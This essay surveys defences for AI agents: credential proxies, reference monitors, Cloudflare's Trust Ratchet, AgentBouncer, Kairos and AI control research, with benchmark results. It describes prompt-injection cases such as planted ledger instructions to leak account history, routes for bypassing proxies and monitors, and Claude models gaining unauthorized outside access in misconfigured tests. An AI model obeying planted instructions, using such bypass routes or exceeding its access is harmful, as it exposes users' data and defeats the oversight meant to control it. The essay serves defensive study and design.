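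Airlock runs the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another. The processor and its firmware isolate the two machines from each other and from the host. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk that it can use independently. It has one channel for network traffic and one for files, and both lead to the supervisor, which checks each request against the user's policy. For approved destinations, the supervisor replaces the agent's fake credentials with real ones. The firmware enforces this arrangement, and neither the agent nor the host can change it while the system is running. If the agent reached the network by another route, it still wouldn't have the user's credentials.

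On 12 tasks, the average completion time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or about 7%. These figures are approximate because no commercial processor had the necessary Arm security features, so the team emulated them on a development board. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of services that the policy permits, and they don't claim to remove every covert channel (a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it, such as timing). Airlock can force a request through the supervisor, but the user's policy still has to be good enough to rule out harmful ones.

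### Why one boundary may not be enough

A monitor often lacks the information it needs to decide whether to allow an action. *Kairos* (2026) also claims to place a reference monitor on every channel, but observes that whether an action is authorized can depend on where its inputs came from and what the user intended. The monitor can only estimate where the inputs came from, and nobody can fully specify the user's intentions in advance. If it must allow or refuse an action immediately, it will either block legitimate work or let attacks through. *Kairos* therefore lets the monitor hold an action's effects and release them later.

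*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the position of a check determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can prevent. A network proxy handles web requests, so it can't detect that an agent has deleted a file inside its sandbox or loaded notes from an earlier session. It also may not have a way to identify figures in a request as coming from a confidential ledger.

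Several designs treat a credential proxy as one layer of a larger architecture. In *Caging the Agents*, the second layer is a sidecar that holds the keys. It replaced a setup in which an audit had found credentials in start-up scripts and in configuration files that any user of the machine could read. An attacker who takes over an agent now gets access to the sidecar rather than the keys. This is a real improvement, but the attacker can still send any request that the sidecar's limits permit.

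*aiAuthZ* likewise doesn't claim to stop a series of calls that are each permitted but harmful in combination. It also reports tests of two agent systems that kept their built-in shell, file and web tools alongside an external gateway. The model used the built-in tools to carry out the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway.

Despite its structural argument, Anthropic partly supports the layered view. It recommends overlapping defences for the agent's environment, the model, and the outside content the agent reads. An outside party showed that an attacker could get files out of Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent, through a domain the agent's proxy permitted. The proxy worked as designed, but it checked only the destination. Anthropic now thinks of permitting a domain as granting every function the domain offers.

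### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Silverlock gives the fullest statement of the layered view in *The Agent Access Model*, which Cloudflare published in August 2026. Cloudflare sells network and security services, so it has a commercial interest in putting checks on the network. The model builds on BeyondCorp, Google's access system for employees, which stopped trusting requests just because they came from inside the company's network. Silverlock extends that distrust to an agent's task, so permission for one action doesn't carry over to the next. The system evaluates each action based on who the agent is, what task someone authorized, and which sensitive resources the task has already accessed.

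In this model, an agent is a single run of a single task, so each new run of the same job counts as a new agent. Google's Beyond Zero uses a reasoning engine to judge each action, whereas Silverlock would limit what the agent can do so that fewer actions need judging.

The identity broker issues a credential when the task starts. The credential names the agent, the task, and the person or system the agent acts for, and expires no later than the task ends. Like Hartman, Silverlock binds the credential to a key, but here the harness holds the key and the model never receives it. DPoP proofs don't cover a request's body or a tool's arguments, so the harness must finalize the complete request before the check and then send it unchanged.

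The access engine decides whether the agent may perform a particular action on a particular resource. Someone writes a template for each kind of task, such as "read these three tables and post to this channel". When a task starts, the engine grants only the permissions that the template, the initiator's own authority and the resource owner's rules all allow. This corresponds to giving each task its own row in Anderson's access matrix. Nothing can expand these permissions during the task.

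The model checks actions at two mediation points, the harness and the network layer. The harness handles tool calls, so it can distinguish reading from updating and restrict a tool's arguments. But a program the agent starts might open its own connection without making a tool call. The network layer should catch that connection, though it can often identify only the destination. A credential-brokering proxy would fit in this layer and, because it decrypts requests, could check them in more detail.

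Silverlock calls for the harness and the network to fail independently where possible. A request that exploits a bug in the harness should still be subject to the network's rules, and a mistake in the network settings shouldn't give the agent new tools. But the two share the system that stores the policy and the task's state, and both must refuse requests if it fails.

### The Trust Ratchet

The Trust Ratchet is meant to stop an agent from reading sensitive data and then sending it somewhere it shouldn't go. When the agent requests protected data, the ratchet removes the abilities that could carry that data out. Like a mechanical ratchet, it moves only one way. Even a human approver can't restore those abilities during the task, and work that needs them has to start as a new task in fresh isolation. The sequence is as follows:

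1. Before the task starts, the policy lists the events that trigger the ratchet and the abilities that each event removes.
2. When the agent makes a protected read, the harness holds the response so that the model can't see it yet.
3. The access engine, harness and network switch to the stricter rules. They discard remembered decisions, stop outdated work, and close or recheck open connections.
4. Each component confirms the change, and the harness then releases the response to the agent.
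5. If a confirmation is late or missing, the response stays blocked.

Some inputs, such as the initial prompt or memory from an earlier session, arrive before the ratchet can act. If nobody has classified these, the task either starts in the restricted state or doesn't start.

Two supporting systems work outside the request path. The activity log collects events from the control points rather than relying on the model's own account. The grant review loop uses these records to suggest changes to task templates, such as removing a permission that many successful runs never used, or adding one if repeated refusals coincided with failed work. A human must approve each change, which then applies only to future tasks. Silverlock warns that repeated refusals are weak evidence by themselves, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden action until it looked routine.

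### The finance-reconciliation example

Silverlock illustrates the model with an agent that a finance team runs each night. The agent collects a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two company ledgers, and posts a summary to a messaging channel. It can also contact the processor's support service about certain exceptions.

When the scheduler starts the task, the access engine sets the agent's maximum permissions for the next ten minutes. The agent may fetch the report, read the two ledgers, use the support service and post one fixed type of message to the finance channel. The identity broker issues a credential for those actions. The model cannot send arbitrary messages or web requests.

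The agent then fetches the settlement report. The policy classifies the report as protected, so the harness holds it while the ratchet moves the task from the "Baseline" state to "Restricted". The agent loses access to the processor and the support service but keeps the two ledgers and the finance message. Once every component has confirmed the change, the harness releases the report and the agent reads the ledgers.

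One ledger entry contains planted instructions to attach the full account history to a support case, and the agent tries to follow them. A fixed list of permissions would have allowed the request because the support service was within the original ceiling, but the restricted state doesn't. The harness blocks the request, and the network separately blocks a direct connection to the same destination.

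The agent can still post its summary. It submits a structured result to a trusted program, which checks and stores the result and returns an identifier. The posting tool accepts only that identifier. The result may contain the reconciliation status and numerical totals but no free text, so the agent has little room to include an account history.

A credential-brokering proxy with a fixed rule for the support service would have attached the credential to the harmful request. But the settlement report also arrived over the network, so a proxy that kept a record of protected responses could have applied this part of the ratchet itself. Some of Silverlock's design is therefore compatible with the monitor view. The proxy would have more difficulty with sensitive data from another source, such as a local file, because it would need the harness to report the read.

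### The limits Silverlock states

The Agent Access Model is a reference architecture, and Silverlock reports no tests of it. Its guarantees hold only if the agent's actions and traffic can't bypass the mediation points. Chinaei's claim for ARM depends on essentially the same condition, so adding layers doesn't remove the need for complete mediation. The model also has more components to verify than a single proxy, and Silverlock doesn't argue that the whole system is small enough to analyze completely.

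Even in the finance example, Silverlock accepts that data could leak through a compromised destination that the policy allows, an output format that permits too much, or a path that isn't mediated. A tool server run by another company has its own network access, which the model doesn't control. A broad ratchet policy will also block harmless work, especially while the classifications are coarse.

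The largest gap concerns agents that serve several people. Suppose an agent summarizes a discussion using revenue data that only Alice may read, and then Bob asks about it. Answering from Alice's data would break the company's access rules, but using only what both may see would make the agent less useful to Alice. Silverlock suggests labelling each piece of data with the authority under which the agent obtained it, and comparing the labels with the permissions of whoever is asking. The labels would have to survive text generation, and the language model can't be relied on to preserve them. Silverlock identifies no widely used system that solves the whole problem, and limits its current model to tasks with a single authority fixed in advance.

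### Where the views part

- Completeness: On the monitor view, one proxy can be enough if it is the only way to reach the services that matter, and holding the credentials helps to make it so. On the layered view, tool calls, local actions and incoming data also need checks, which no single point can provide.
- Protection of the proxy: Supporters of the monitor view want a small program that the agent can't reach, ideally with hardware isolation. Supporters of the layered view expect some component to fail and want another check behind it, although this means more code to verify.
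- Whose authority is used: A proxy can look up the credential and rules for an agent or session. Silverlock would tie authority to one task for one person and reduce it as the task goes on. Neither approach yet works fully for an agent that several people share.
- Leakage: Keeping credentials out of the sandbox protects the secrets themselves. The layered view adds that what an agent has already read should limit what it may send, even to permitted services.
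- What the record shows: If every outside request passes through the proxy, its log can cover all of them. The layered view also calls for records from the harness and other control points, to connect each request with the task and the person behind it.

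## How AI control research approaches the same problem

The monitor view and the layered view both rely on checking an agent's actions against permissions written in advance. Researchers in AI control, a branch of AI safety, also consider whether an agent might deliberately use its permissions to do harm. They look for safeguards that would hold even if the model were working against the people who deploy it.

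### Planning for a disloyal agent

Developers try to train models whose goals and actions match what people intend, a property they call alignment. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* explains that current methods can't guarantee alignment, and that misaligned models could do more damage as they become more capable. Control methods therefore restrict what a model can do and use other models to monitor it. Testers then try to defeat these safeguards.

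Google DeepMind has a similar plan for the agents it uses internally. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) compares an untrusted agent to a rogue employee who already has access to the office. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) describes this as an assumption for security planning. Alignment remains the company's main defence, and trusted AI systems supervise agents by reviewing their reasoning, plans and actions, and can block harmful ones. The company analysed a million coding tasks and found that most events its monitoring system flagged came from misunderstanding or overeagerness rather than hostile intent.

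OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, separates two arguments that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. Under "system architecture", the model lacks the access it would need, for example because the developer has limited its credentials. Under "system oversight", people and other AI systems detect harmful actions and stop them. A credential-brokering proxy mainly supports the architecture argument. Under the framework, a developer can rely on one such argument alone if it covers every plausible known route to harm.

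In practice, OpenAI combines alignment and sandboxing with blocking safeguards and monitoring, as described in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). But the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### Comparison with the classical monitor

Anderson also assumed a hostile party with legitimate access and declined to argue about motive. Both Anderson's approach and AI control research put the check outside the untrusted program. They differ mainly in the check's decision method and in what counts as evidence that the check works.

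| | Classical reference monitor | AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Who is distrusted | A user with legitimate access, and any program that user runs | The model itself, even if its user is honest |
| What is trusted | The monitor's hardware and software, and whoever sets the permissions | The supervising models and people, and the systems that carry out their decisions |
| Basis of a decision | A fixed rule: is this access on the list? | Largely a judgment: is this action harmful? |
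| What a decision covers | One access | An action in the context of the agent's plans and earlier behaviour |
| Source of assurance | Proof, or analysis and testing that are complete | Measured performance under adversarial testing |

Shah and Flynn measure their system by the share of traffic it monitors, the share of misaligned behaviour it catches, and how quickly it responds. Complete mediation would require monitoring 100% of traffic, whereas developers of a control system can report a lower share and try to raise it. Control also allows supervisors to review low-risk, reversible actions afterwards. A reference monitor has to approve or deny each access beforehand, as Shah and Flynn would require for the most dangerous actions.

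The two traditions differ most on assurance. Anderson warned against treating failed attacks as evidence of security. Control researchers still rely on attack tests because nobody can prove how a language model will judge every action, but they try to make the tests as hard as possible. OpenAI, for example, suggests letting testers train an arbitrarily adversarial agent or play one themselves.

The results can support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The AI Security Institute sketched one for an agent that must not leak sensitive data. That safety case depends on testers bringing out the model's full ability to leak data, on the safeguards working at least as well in deployment as in the test, and on developers making cautious predictions from the results. Anderson's warning applies to the first of these conditions. OpenAI's *Towards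 safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

### The weaknesses of rules and judges

A rule can't detect harmful use of a permitted action. If a coding agent may write to its own branch, it can use that permission to fix a bug or to add a deliberate flaw. A reference monitor that met all of Anderson's requirements would allow both.

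Fixed rules are also hard to write for agents. In Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself* (2026), Flynn, Google DeepMind's vice president of security and privacy, says that it may be unclear whom an agent is working for, and that one agent may do work that spans several human roles. Flynn wants permissions that change in real time with the task. Silverlock's task templates meet part of this need, but someone still has to foresee what each task requires.

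A judge can consider the purpose of an action, but it can be wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors as imperfect and vulnerable to attack. It adds that developers increasingly depend on AI systems to oversee other AI systems, though nobody has verified the overseers' alignment. An attacker may also mislead the judge. Silverlock accepts that an agent's apparent intent can inform a decision, but warns that an attacker can shape that intent through the same text that misleads the agent. Supervisors that read an agent's visible reasoning may not find its real reasons there.

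In its guidance on agent security, Google recommends combining fixed controls with defences that use a model's reasoning. Two recent designs show what this could look like.

### AgentBouncer

To open a file, start another program or connect to a network, software must make a system call, a request to the operating system. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a monitor, explicitly based on the reference monitor concept, that intercepts these calls when a coding agent uses a tool. The operating system holds each call until AgentBouncer allows or blocks it, so the monitor can stop a harmful action inside a tool that looks harmless.

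AgentBouncer goes through up to four steps:

1. If its language model, the arbiter, has already ruled on the same request during this run, AgentBouncer repeats that decision.
2. Otherwise it consults a preset profile of 60 rules, all of which permit something, such as running standard system programs.
3. If no rule applies, it checks whether the arbiter has already approved everything in the same folder or under the same web address.
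4. If not, it asks the arbiter.

The arbiter receives the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's explanation for it. It assesses whether each request is necessary and whether it is safe. It should refuse an unsafe request however necessary it seems, and the less clear the need, the more clearly safe the request must be. A refused request fails as if the tool lacked permission, and the tool can often continue running. Network traffic must go through a proxy that decrypts web requests so the arbiter can see their full address and content.

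Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four routes of attack: planted instructions, a malicious tool, a planted script and a poisoned code repository. In each of the 340 tests, the agent was also working on a real programming task. They compared AgentBouncer with several other defences, including AgentSpec, which applies handwritten rules to tool calls, and AgentSentinel, which has a model review events after they happen. They also tested AgentBouncer without its arbiter, so that it refused everything outside the preset profile.

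| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| AgentSpec | 28.82% | 63.53% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.82% | 76.47% |
| AgentBouncer, preset profile only | 0% | 8.24% |
| AgentBouncer, complete | 10.59% | 72.94% |

The version without the arbiter is the best evidence for adding judgment to rules. It stopped every attack but also stopped the agent from saving changes to the code, so the agent could hardly do its job. With the arbiter, the agent completed about as many tasks as an unsupervised one. AgentSentinel's results show the value of deciding in advance, because in 24 attacks the full damage occurred even though AgentSentinel shut down the program responsible.

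The complete system added an average of 47 seconds (79%) and $0.0036 (38%) to each task. The overhead was this low because the arbiter ruled on only 7.8 of about 28,000 decisions per task, or 0.03%. The profile and remembered rulings settled the rest. Joos and Pradel estimate that sending every decision to the arbiter would have cost about $13 per task and taken more than 25 hours.

Most of the 36 successful attacks involved a step that didn't look clearly harmful by itself, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Two succeeded because AgentBouncer relied on an earlier approval that was too broad, the kind of shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. Attacks that added text to the user's task, which the arbiter reads, succeeded about twice as often as the others.

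These results are weaker evidence about a disloyal agent. Joos and Pradel assume that the agent may be misled or misaligned but isn't malicious, and they used a fixed set of attacks. The arbiter also reads the agent's explanation, which Hartman's broker must ignore. In the main test, the agent and the arbiter used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so they may well have shared some blind spots.

AgentBouncer also leaves passwords and keys where the agent can read them and depends on the arbiter to stop the agent from sending them out. An operator could add a credential-brokering proxy so that a mistake by the arbiter wouldn't expose a key.

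### Google's Beyond Zero

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) proposes a broader system for both employees and agents. Its "floor" is a set of fixed policies that always apply. Above it, a reasoning engine decides whether a particular action on a particular resource is safe, based on who is asking, their assigned work, their other recent actions and how sensitive the data is.

The engine can allow the action, deny it or issue a challenge. A challenge might require a person to justify the request, touch a security key or get a manager's approval. If the engine detects signs of serious abuse, it can withdraw some or all of the person's or agent's access, and sometimes only the security team can restore it.

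A model can't reason at length about every request, because Google's systems have to authorize tens of millions of machine-driven actions per second. AI therefore does much of the analysis in advance, for example by classifying documents and recording who is working on what. A fast check uses this information when a request arrives, and a slower analysis looks for suspicious patterns across many requests.

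In the paper's example, an agent that may read sales reports tries to open a confidential strategy document. Google's older system, BeyondCorp, allows this because the agent and its user both have valid identities. Under Beyond Zero, a policy requires a relevant work assignment for such data, but the user works only on financial services accounts in one region. The user must confirm that the request was intentional and then get approval from the team that owns the document. When the user fails these challenges and the slower analysis finds signs of data theft, the system restricts the user's access.

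The rule that triggers the challenges is fixed, but it relies on information that AI prepared. If a model had classified the document as routine, the same rule would have let the request through. Verifying the rule therefore isn't enough to show that its decisions are right.

*Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) reports that early internal prototypes and deployments have improved Google's detection of access abuse, but it gives no figures. The evidence for Beyond Zero is therefore much weaker than the evidence for AgentBouncer.

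### Can a monitor with a model inside be verified?

On a plain reading of Anderson's third requirement, a large language model is far too big to qualify as a reference monitor. Casper and colleagues conclude that current methods of proof can't give strong assurance about how the most advanced models behave. Valente and Zalewski concede that a fully dynamic system would be hard to verify, which is one reason they keep fixed policies.

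The best reply is to limit the model's authority so that the proof doesn't have to cover its judgment. Fixed rules would define the most an agent may do, and the model could only refuse or delay requests within those limits. Even its worst mistake would then give the agent only access that the rules already allowed. Engineers would need to verify that every request reaches the check and that nothing in the model's answer can override the rules. Casper and colleagues list the software used to contain AI systems as a possible target for formal proof. The model's judgment would still need the adversarial tests that control researchers use.

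Silverlock considers Cloudflare's model and Beyond Zero compatible because operators can inspect and test a fixed boundary even if a reasoning engine works within it.

AgentBouncer, as tested, differs because its arbiter grants requests that the preset profile doesn't cover, so a mistake can give the agent new access. An operator could add prohibitions that the arbiter can't override, but the default profile has none. Beyond Zero comes closer because its engine mostly adds restrictions to the fixed policies. But Valente and Zalewski also expect the engine to waive some security checks when it rates the risk as low. Engineers can't include any check the engine can waive in the part they claim to have verified.

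The drawback of this reply is that limits loose enough for open-ended work also permit a lot of harm, while AgentBouncer's preset profile showed how little an agent can do under tight ones. Casper and colleagues mention research on models that would estimate the probability that an action is unsafe, with known bounds on the error, but this remains a proposal. For now, engineers could at best prove that an agent stays within its fixed limits, and would have to rely on test results for harm within them. In a credential-brokering proxy, fixed rules should therefore determine which credentials an agent may use and where, and a model should only be able to withhold them.

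## Whether every action can be made to pass through the proxy

A proxy's rules apply only to requests that reach the proxy. Anderson required that every reference a program makes go through the mechanism, and whether a credential-brokering proxy can meet that requirement depends on what its operator claims. The operator might claim that the agent can use a credential only through the proxy, or that it can affect anything outside its sandbox only through the proxy. The claim about effects is much harder to establish, but it is closer to what Anderson meant, because a reference monitor checks access to data, devices and programs whether or not a password is involved.

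### Effects that bypass a credential proxy

Writing files to a developer's computer is the clearest example of an action that bypasses the proxy. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that runs each coding agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A proxy outside the microVM adds API keys to the agent's requests, so the agent never has the keys. With Docker's standard run command, though, the agent can also write to the developer's project folder. Some files there run automatically when the developer commits, builds or opens the project. An agent could therefore write code that later runs outside the microVM, with the developer's own access, without sending the proxy a request. Docker advises developers to review the folder as they would a contribution from someone they don't trust.

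Docker also offers a mode in which the agent works on a private copy of the repository and the developer chooses which changes to bring back. In this mode the agent can't alter the original folder, but it can still read it. If the developer left a file of passwords there, the agent can read that too, so even the claim about credentials is false.

Many services don't require a credential. According to Infisical's *Security & Architecture*, the company's Agent Proxy forwards requests to hosts it has no rule for, unchanged and without a credential. This is the default because much of an agent's traffic is reading documentation, copying public repositories and installing packages. An agent could also send data to a public website this way. Operators can instead set the proxy to reject requests to hosts it has no rule for, so that it allows only the hosts in its rules. Requests to other programs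 on the agent's machine skip the proxy under either setting.

An agent may also be able to use a session that someone else has opened. Secure Shell (SSH) is a common protocol for logging in to other computers, and many developers run a helper program that keeps their SSH keys unlocked and answers login challenges for other software. Docker makes this helper available inside the microVM by default. The private key stays outside, but any program in the microVM can use the helper to authenticate or sign something. The agent can therefore act as the developer without going through the credential proxy. For this reason, Infisical removes access to these helpers when it runs an agent on a developer's computer. Its proxy can't handle SSH logins because it brokers only web requests.

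Tools can create another gap, because some of the tool servers that a Docker user can connect to an agent run on the developer's computer, outside the microVM. A call to one of these tools can have effects on that computer that the microVM does not contain. Cloudflare's model puts a check in the harness as well as on the network partly because a network check can miss what a tool call does.

If a service rejects requests without a credential and only the proxy has one, an operator can reasonably claim complete mediation for that service. To claim it for everything the agent does, the operator would also need to control the agent's files, its network and any program outside the sandbox that carries out its instructions.

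### How often the broker gets to check

Even where a service requires a credential, only one of the three brokering models, the proxy gateway, is "always invoked" in Anderson's sense. The other two run a check only when they hand over a credential, yet Hartman recommends one of them, minting short-lived tokens.

That recommendation is hard to reconcile with Hartman's own list of threats. Threat TM-11, which Hartman rates as high severity, is that an agent bypasses the broker and calls a service directly. In one scenario, an agent obtains a token legitimately and uses it to call the service before the token expires. But every normal call in the token-minting model works that way. The call in the scenario is also outside the audit trail, but a broker that isn't on the route can't record any call unless the agent or the service reports it.

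With token minting, the service itself checks every call against the token's permissions, which may be enough if the service's permissions are very precise. But the service's authorization code then becomes part of the reference validation mechanism, and the operator usually can't inspect it. The service also can't check anything that its permissions don't express, such as whether the agent has already finished the task that justified the token.

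The more common defence is that short lifetimes and narrow permissions limit the harm. But a time limit doesn't restrict how much an agent can do before the token expires. With a 60-second token, an agent making ten calls a second could make 600 calls after a single check, and deleting something important may take only one. Hartman acknowledges that "even a short-lived token can cause significant damage if misused". The draft recommends monitoring how agents use their tokens and having a way to cut off access mid-task.

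An attacker who controlled several agents could also combine their narrow tokens to do something that no single token allows. Hartman would look for suspicious patterns across agents, but the broker must first learn what normal behaviour looks like in each new deployment. Short-lived, narrow tokens are a sensible way to limit damage, particularly for large volumes of low-risk reading, but they do not provide complete mediation. Hartman in effect concedes this by sending calls through the proxy when a service does not reliably revoke tokens.

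A proxy gateway can also act on outdated permissions. Infisical's Agent Proxy refreshes its record of each agent's permissions every 60 seconds by default, so it may keep applying a credential for up to a minute after an administrator withdraws permission. In that respect it is no better than a token that expires after 60 seconds, but it still receives each request and can refuse one because of its destination or content.

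Emergencies are a further test, since Saltzer and Schroeder wanted checks to continue during recovery and maintenance. If Hartman's policy service, credential store or audit log fails, the broker stops issuing credentials. In an emergency, two people together can override the policy service. The override expires after 30 minutes by default, is still logged and leads to a compulsory review. Hartman worries that staff under pressure will otherwise create undocumented bypasses. An official, time-limited exemption is probably better than those bypasses, but by Anderson's standard it is still an exemption, and someone has to verify it.

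### Cooperation and enforcement

Infisical's *Credential Brokering 101* relies on the `HTTPS_PROXY` setting to route the agent's traffic through the broker. It adds that operators can block all other outgoing traffic "for extra hardening", so that the broker is the only way out.

This order of priorities is reasonable for hiding secrets, since an agent that bypasses the proxy still has only a placeholder. But blocking the other routes is the main requirement for a reference monitor, because otherwise the proxy checks only the traffic that programs happen to send it.

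Hartman draws three lessons from cloud access security brokers, which companies put between their staff and cloud services to enforce rules about data and access. These products have had the same problem for over a decade, because staff can often reach a cloud service by another route.

1. The agent must have no direct access to credentials. It should have no network route to the vault, no permission to read secrets and no access to files that contain them.
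2. The network should enforce the route. Firewall rules can block direct connections to brokered services, a companion program can intercept outgoing traffic, or the system that looks up internet addresses can return the proxy's address instead of the service's.
3. Operators should look for bypasses anyway, because an agent might tunnel through a destination that the rules allow. They can compare the service's own logs with the broker's records, and plant decoy credentials that nobody has a legitimate reason to use.

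A compromised agent will try to call services directly, so a control that depends on the agent's cooperation fails when it is needed. The security section of Hartman's draft says that network enforcement must prevent such bypasses. But the detailed design says only that implementations should include network enforcement, and none of the draft's three feature tiers lists it. Someone could therefore build the minimum version of the system and still let agents call services directly.

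The lesson also conflicts with minting tokens, because the agent can't use its token if the firewall blocks direct connections to the brokered service. The companion program would resolve the conflict by checking tokens on the way out, but it would then be a proxy on every call, which minting tokens was supposed to avoid.

Several products force an agent's traffic through the proxy. Desai (2026), writing for Onyx, which makes an agent called Craft, points out in *Secure Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent's code can "trivially ignore" a proxy setting. Craft's sandbox therefore starts with a firewall that drops all outgoing traffic except to the proxy, and it tests the firewall rules before any of the user's code runs. A second rule, in the cluster of machines that hosts the sandbox, imposes the same limit from outside, so an agent that took full control of its sandbox would still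 have no direct route to the internet. Craft's proxy can judge only web traffic, so the firewall has to block everything else.

METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* documents Hawk, the independent evaluation organization's platform for testing AI agents. Hawk's sandboxes have no internet access by default. At the strict setting, a sandbox can usually reach only the hosts that the operator names, through an outside proxy that can also add credentials. A program that ignores the proxy reaches none of those hosts. METR notes that the network limits which hosts an agent can reach, but not what it does there, and recommends human approval of tool calls to control the agent's actions.

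When the proxy is only a setting, an incompatible program connects directly and nobody may notice, whereas an enforced boundary makes the program fail, so someone has to fix it. Infisical's proxy for developers' own computers disables address lookups inside the sandbox, so a program that ignores the proxy gets an error and the agent can't use lookups to smuggle data out.

However, how well Infisical confines the agent depends on the machine. On some Linux computers, the private network that closes the direct route isn't available. Infisical then prints a warning and lets the agent share the computer's network, so routing again depends on each program following the proxy settings. On Windows, Infisical runs only with the sandbox switched off. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes a similar gap in the Hermes agent. The first release connected the proxy to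 agents running in Docker but not to those on four other systems that Hermes supports. An agent may therefore be able to bypass the proxy in some installations of a product but not in others.

Hartman's stated residual risk for TM-11 is similar. It includes computers with broad network access and weak internal barriers, and places where network enforcement isn't practical, such as shared development machines that don't isolate programs in containers. Coding agents could plausibly run in these places, so this exception could be large.

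### Kairos: covering files as well as requests

Like Airlock, *Kairos* (October 2026) puts the agent in a virtual machine with a few controlled exits. The microVM's three exits are a channel to the working folder, a channel for network traffic, and the terminal that carries the task in and the answer out. A firewall rule redirects all outgoing traffic to a proxy that decrypts web requests. The monitor receives the same kinds of file operation and network request whether the agent calls a tool or runs a script it has written, so the monitor doesn't depend on reports from the harness.

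The design guarantees that every effect passes through the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that an effect the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside. These guarantees are meant to hold even if the agent is fully hostile, but they depend on the microVM having no other channels to the outside and on the host computer and the monitor working correctly.

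The monitor first checks whether the operator has forbidden an effect. It then checks whether the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient or web address, came from a trusted source, and whether the data may go to that destination. If both answers are yes, the monitor releases the effect. Otherwise it defers the decision to an "oracle", which can be a person but was a separate language model in the tests. The oracle can release only deferred effects, so it can't override a refusal.

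The agent can often keep working while a decision is pending. The monitor stores the agent's file changes in a separate layer, holds requests that would change something at another service, and gives the agent a stand-in reply to each held request. If the oracle approves, the monitor applies the file changes to the real folder and sends the held requests. If not, it discards them and tells the agent. A stand-in reply won't work for a request that fetches information because the agent needs the real answer, so the oracle has to decide before the request goes out.

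In the paper's example, an agent follows an outside guide and adds a small script to a repository. The change could be part of a normal installation, so the monitor holds it. When the script runs, it tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks that request, which gives the oracle good reason to discard the script. A credential proxy could not have controlled the change to the repository.

The researchers tested Kairos on three sets of tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. AgentDojo has 629 attack cases. AgentDyn has 560 and uses more open-ended tasks. AutoDojo has 389, and its attacker rewrites each attack over six rounds to get past the defence. Each table cell gives the result without a defence, then with Kairos.

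| Benchmark and agent model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% | 59.8% → 69.5% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% | 55.5% → 37.1% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% | not reported |

On AgentDojo, agents completed more tasks under attack with the defence than without it. An agent that follows planted instructions often abandons the user's task, and the refusal notice includes an instruction to continue with that task. On AgentDyn, later steps often depended on effects that the monitor was still holding. The success rate was 90% of its usual level for tasks that continued past one held effect and 62% for tasks that continued past two or more.

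The OpenAI models in the table are old by late-2026 standards, but the newer Qwen3.6-35B showed the same pattern on AgentDojo, where attack success fell from 28.3% to 1.3%. A strict version that refused every doubtful effect stopped about as many attacks as the full system, but it completed only 42.7% of AgentDojo's tasks when there was no attack. The rival defence CaMeL let through only 0.2% of attacks, but it completed only 38.0% of tasks.

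The overhead is small. Monitoring adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each web request. The oracle increases the amount of text the models process by 17.7% in normal use and 33.6% under attack.

These results are good evidence for the policy and the oracle, but they don't test complete mediation. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the agent had no real boundary to cross. Instead, the researchers used an adapter that turned each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor. The adapter also supplied tool names and input roles, which a monitor at the real boundary wouldn't have, so more decisions would probably go to the oracle in practice. The claim that nothing gets past the monitor depends on the design and its assumptions, much as Chinaei's claim for ARM depends on how the operator routes tool calls.

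The system also leaves several things outside the monitor's control:

- The microVM's own system files, which include the agent's tools and credentials.
- Traffic to the company that provides the language model. The proxy decrypts and logs this traffic but always lets it through, on the assumption that the provider isn't working with the attacker.
- Escape from the microVM, and covert channels.
- Harm from the text of the agent's answer.

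The first exclusion shows that controlling an agent's effects and hiding credentials from it are separate tasks. *Kairos* describes a way to control what leaves the sandbox while the secrets stay inside, whereas a simple credential proxy keeps the secrets outside without controlling what leaves. The two would combine well because the monitor already has a proxy that decrypts every web request and could replace placeholders with credentials there. Hawk avoids the second exclusion by having its trusted runner call the language model from outside the sandbox, so the code inside needs neither a model key nor a route to the provider. That works only if the agent's main loop can run outside the sandbox, and Kairos is meant for finished products that cannot be taken apart.

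### Boundaries left open by mistake

All of these designs depend on someone setting up the boundary correctly. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests should have been offline, but a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet.

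According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor the partner that built the tests knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first review, of about 141,000 test runs, missed some runs with internet access. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

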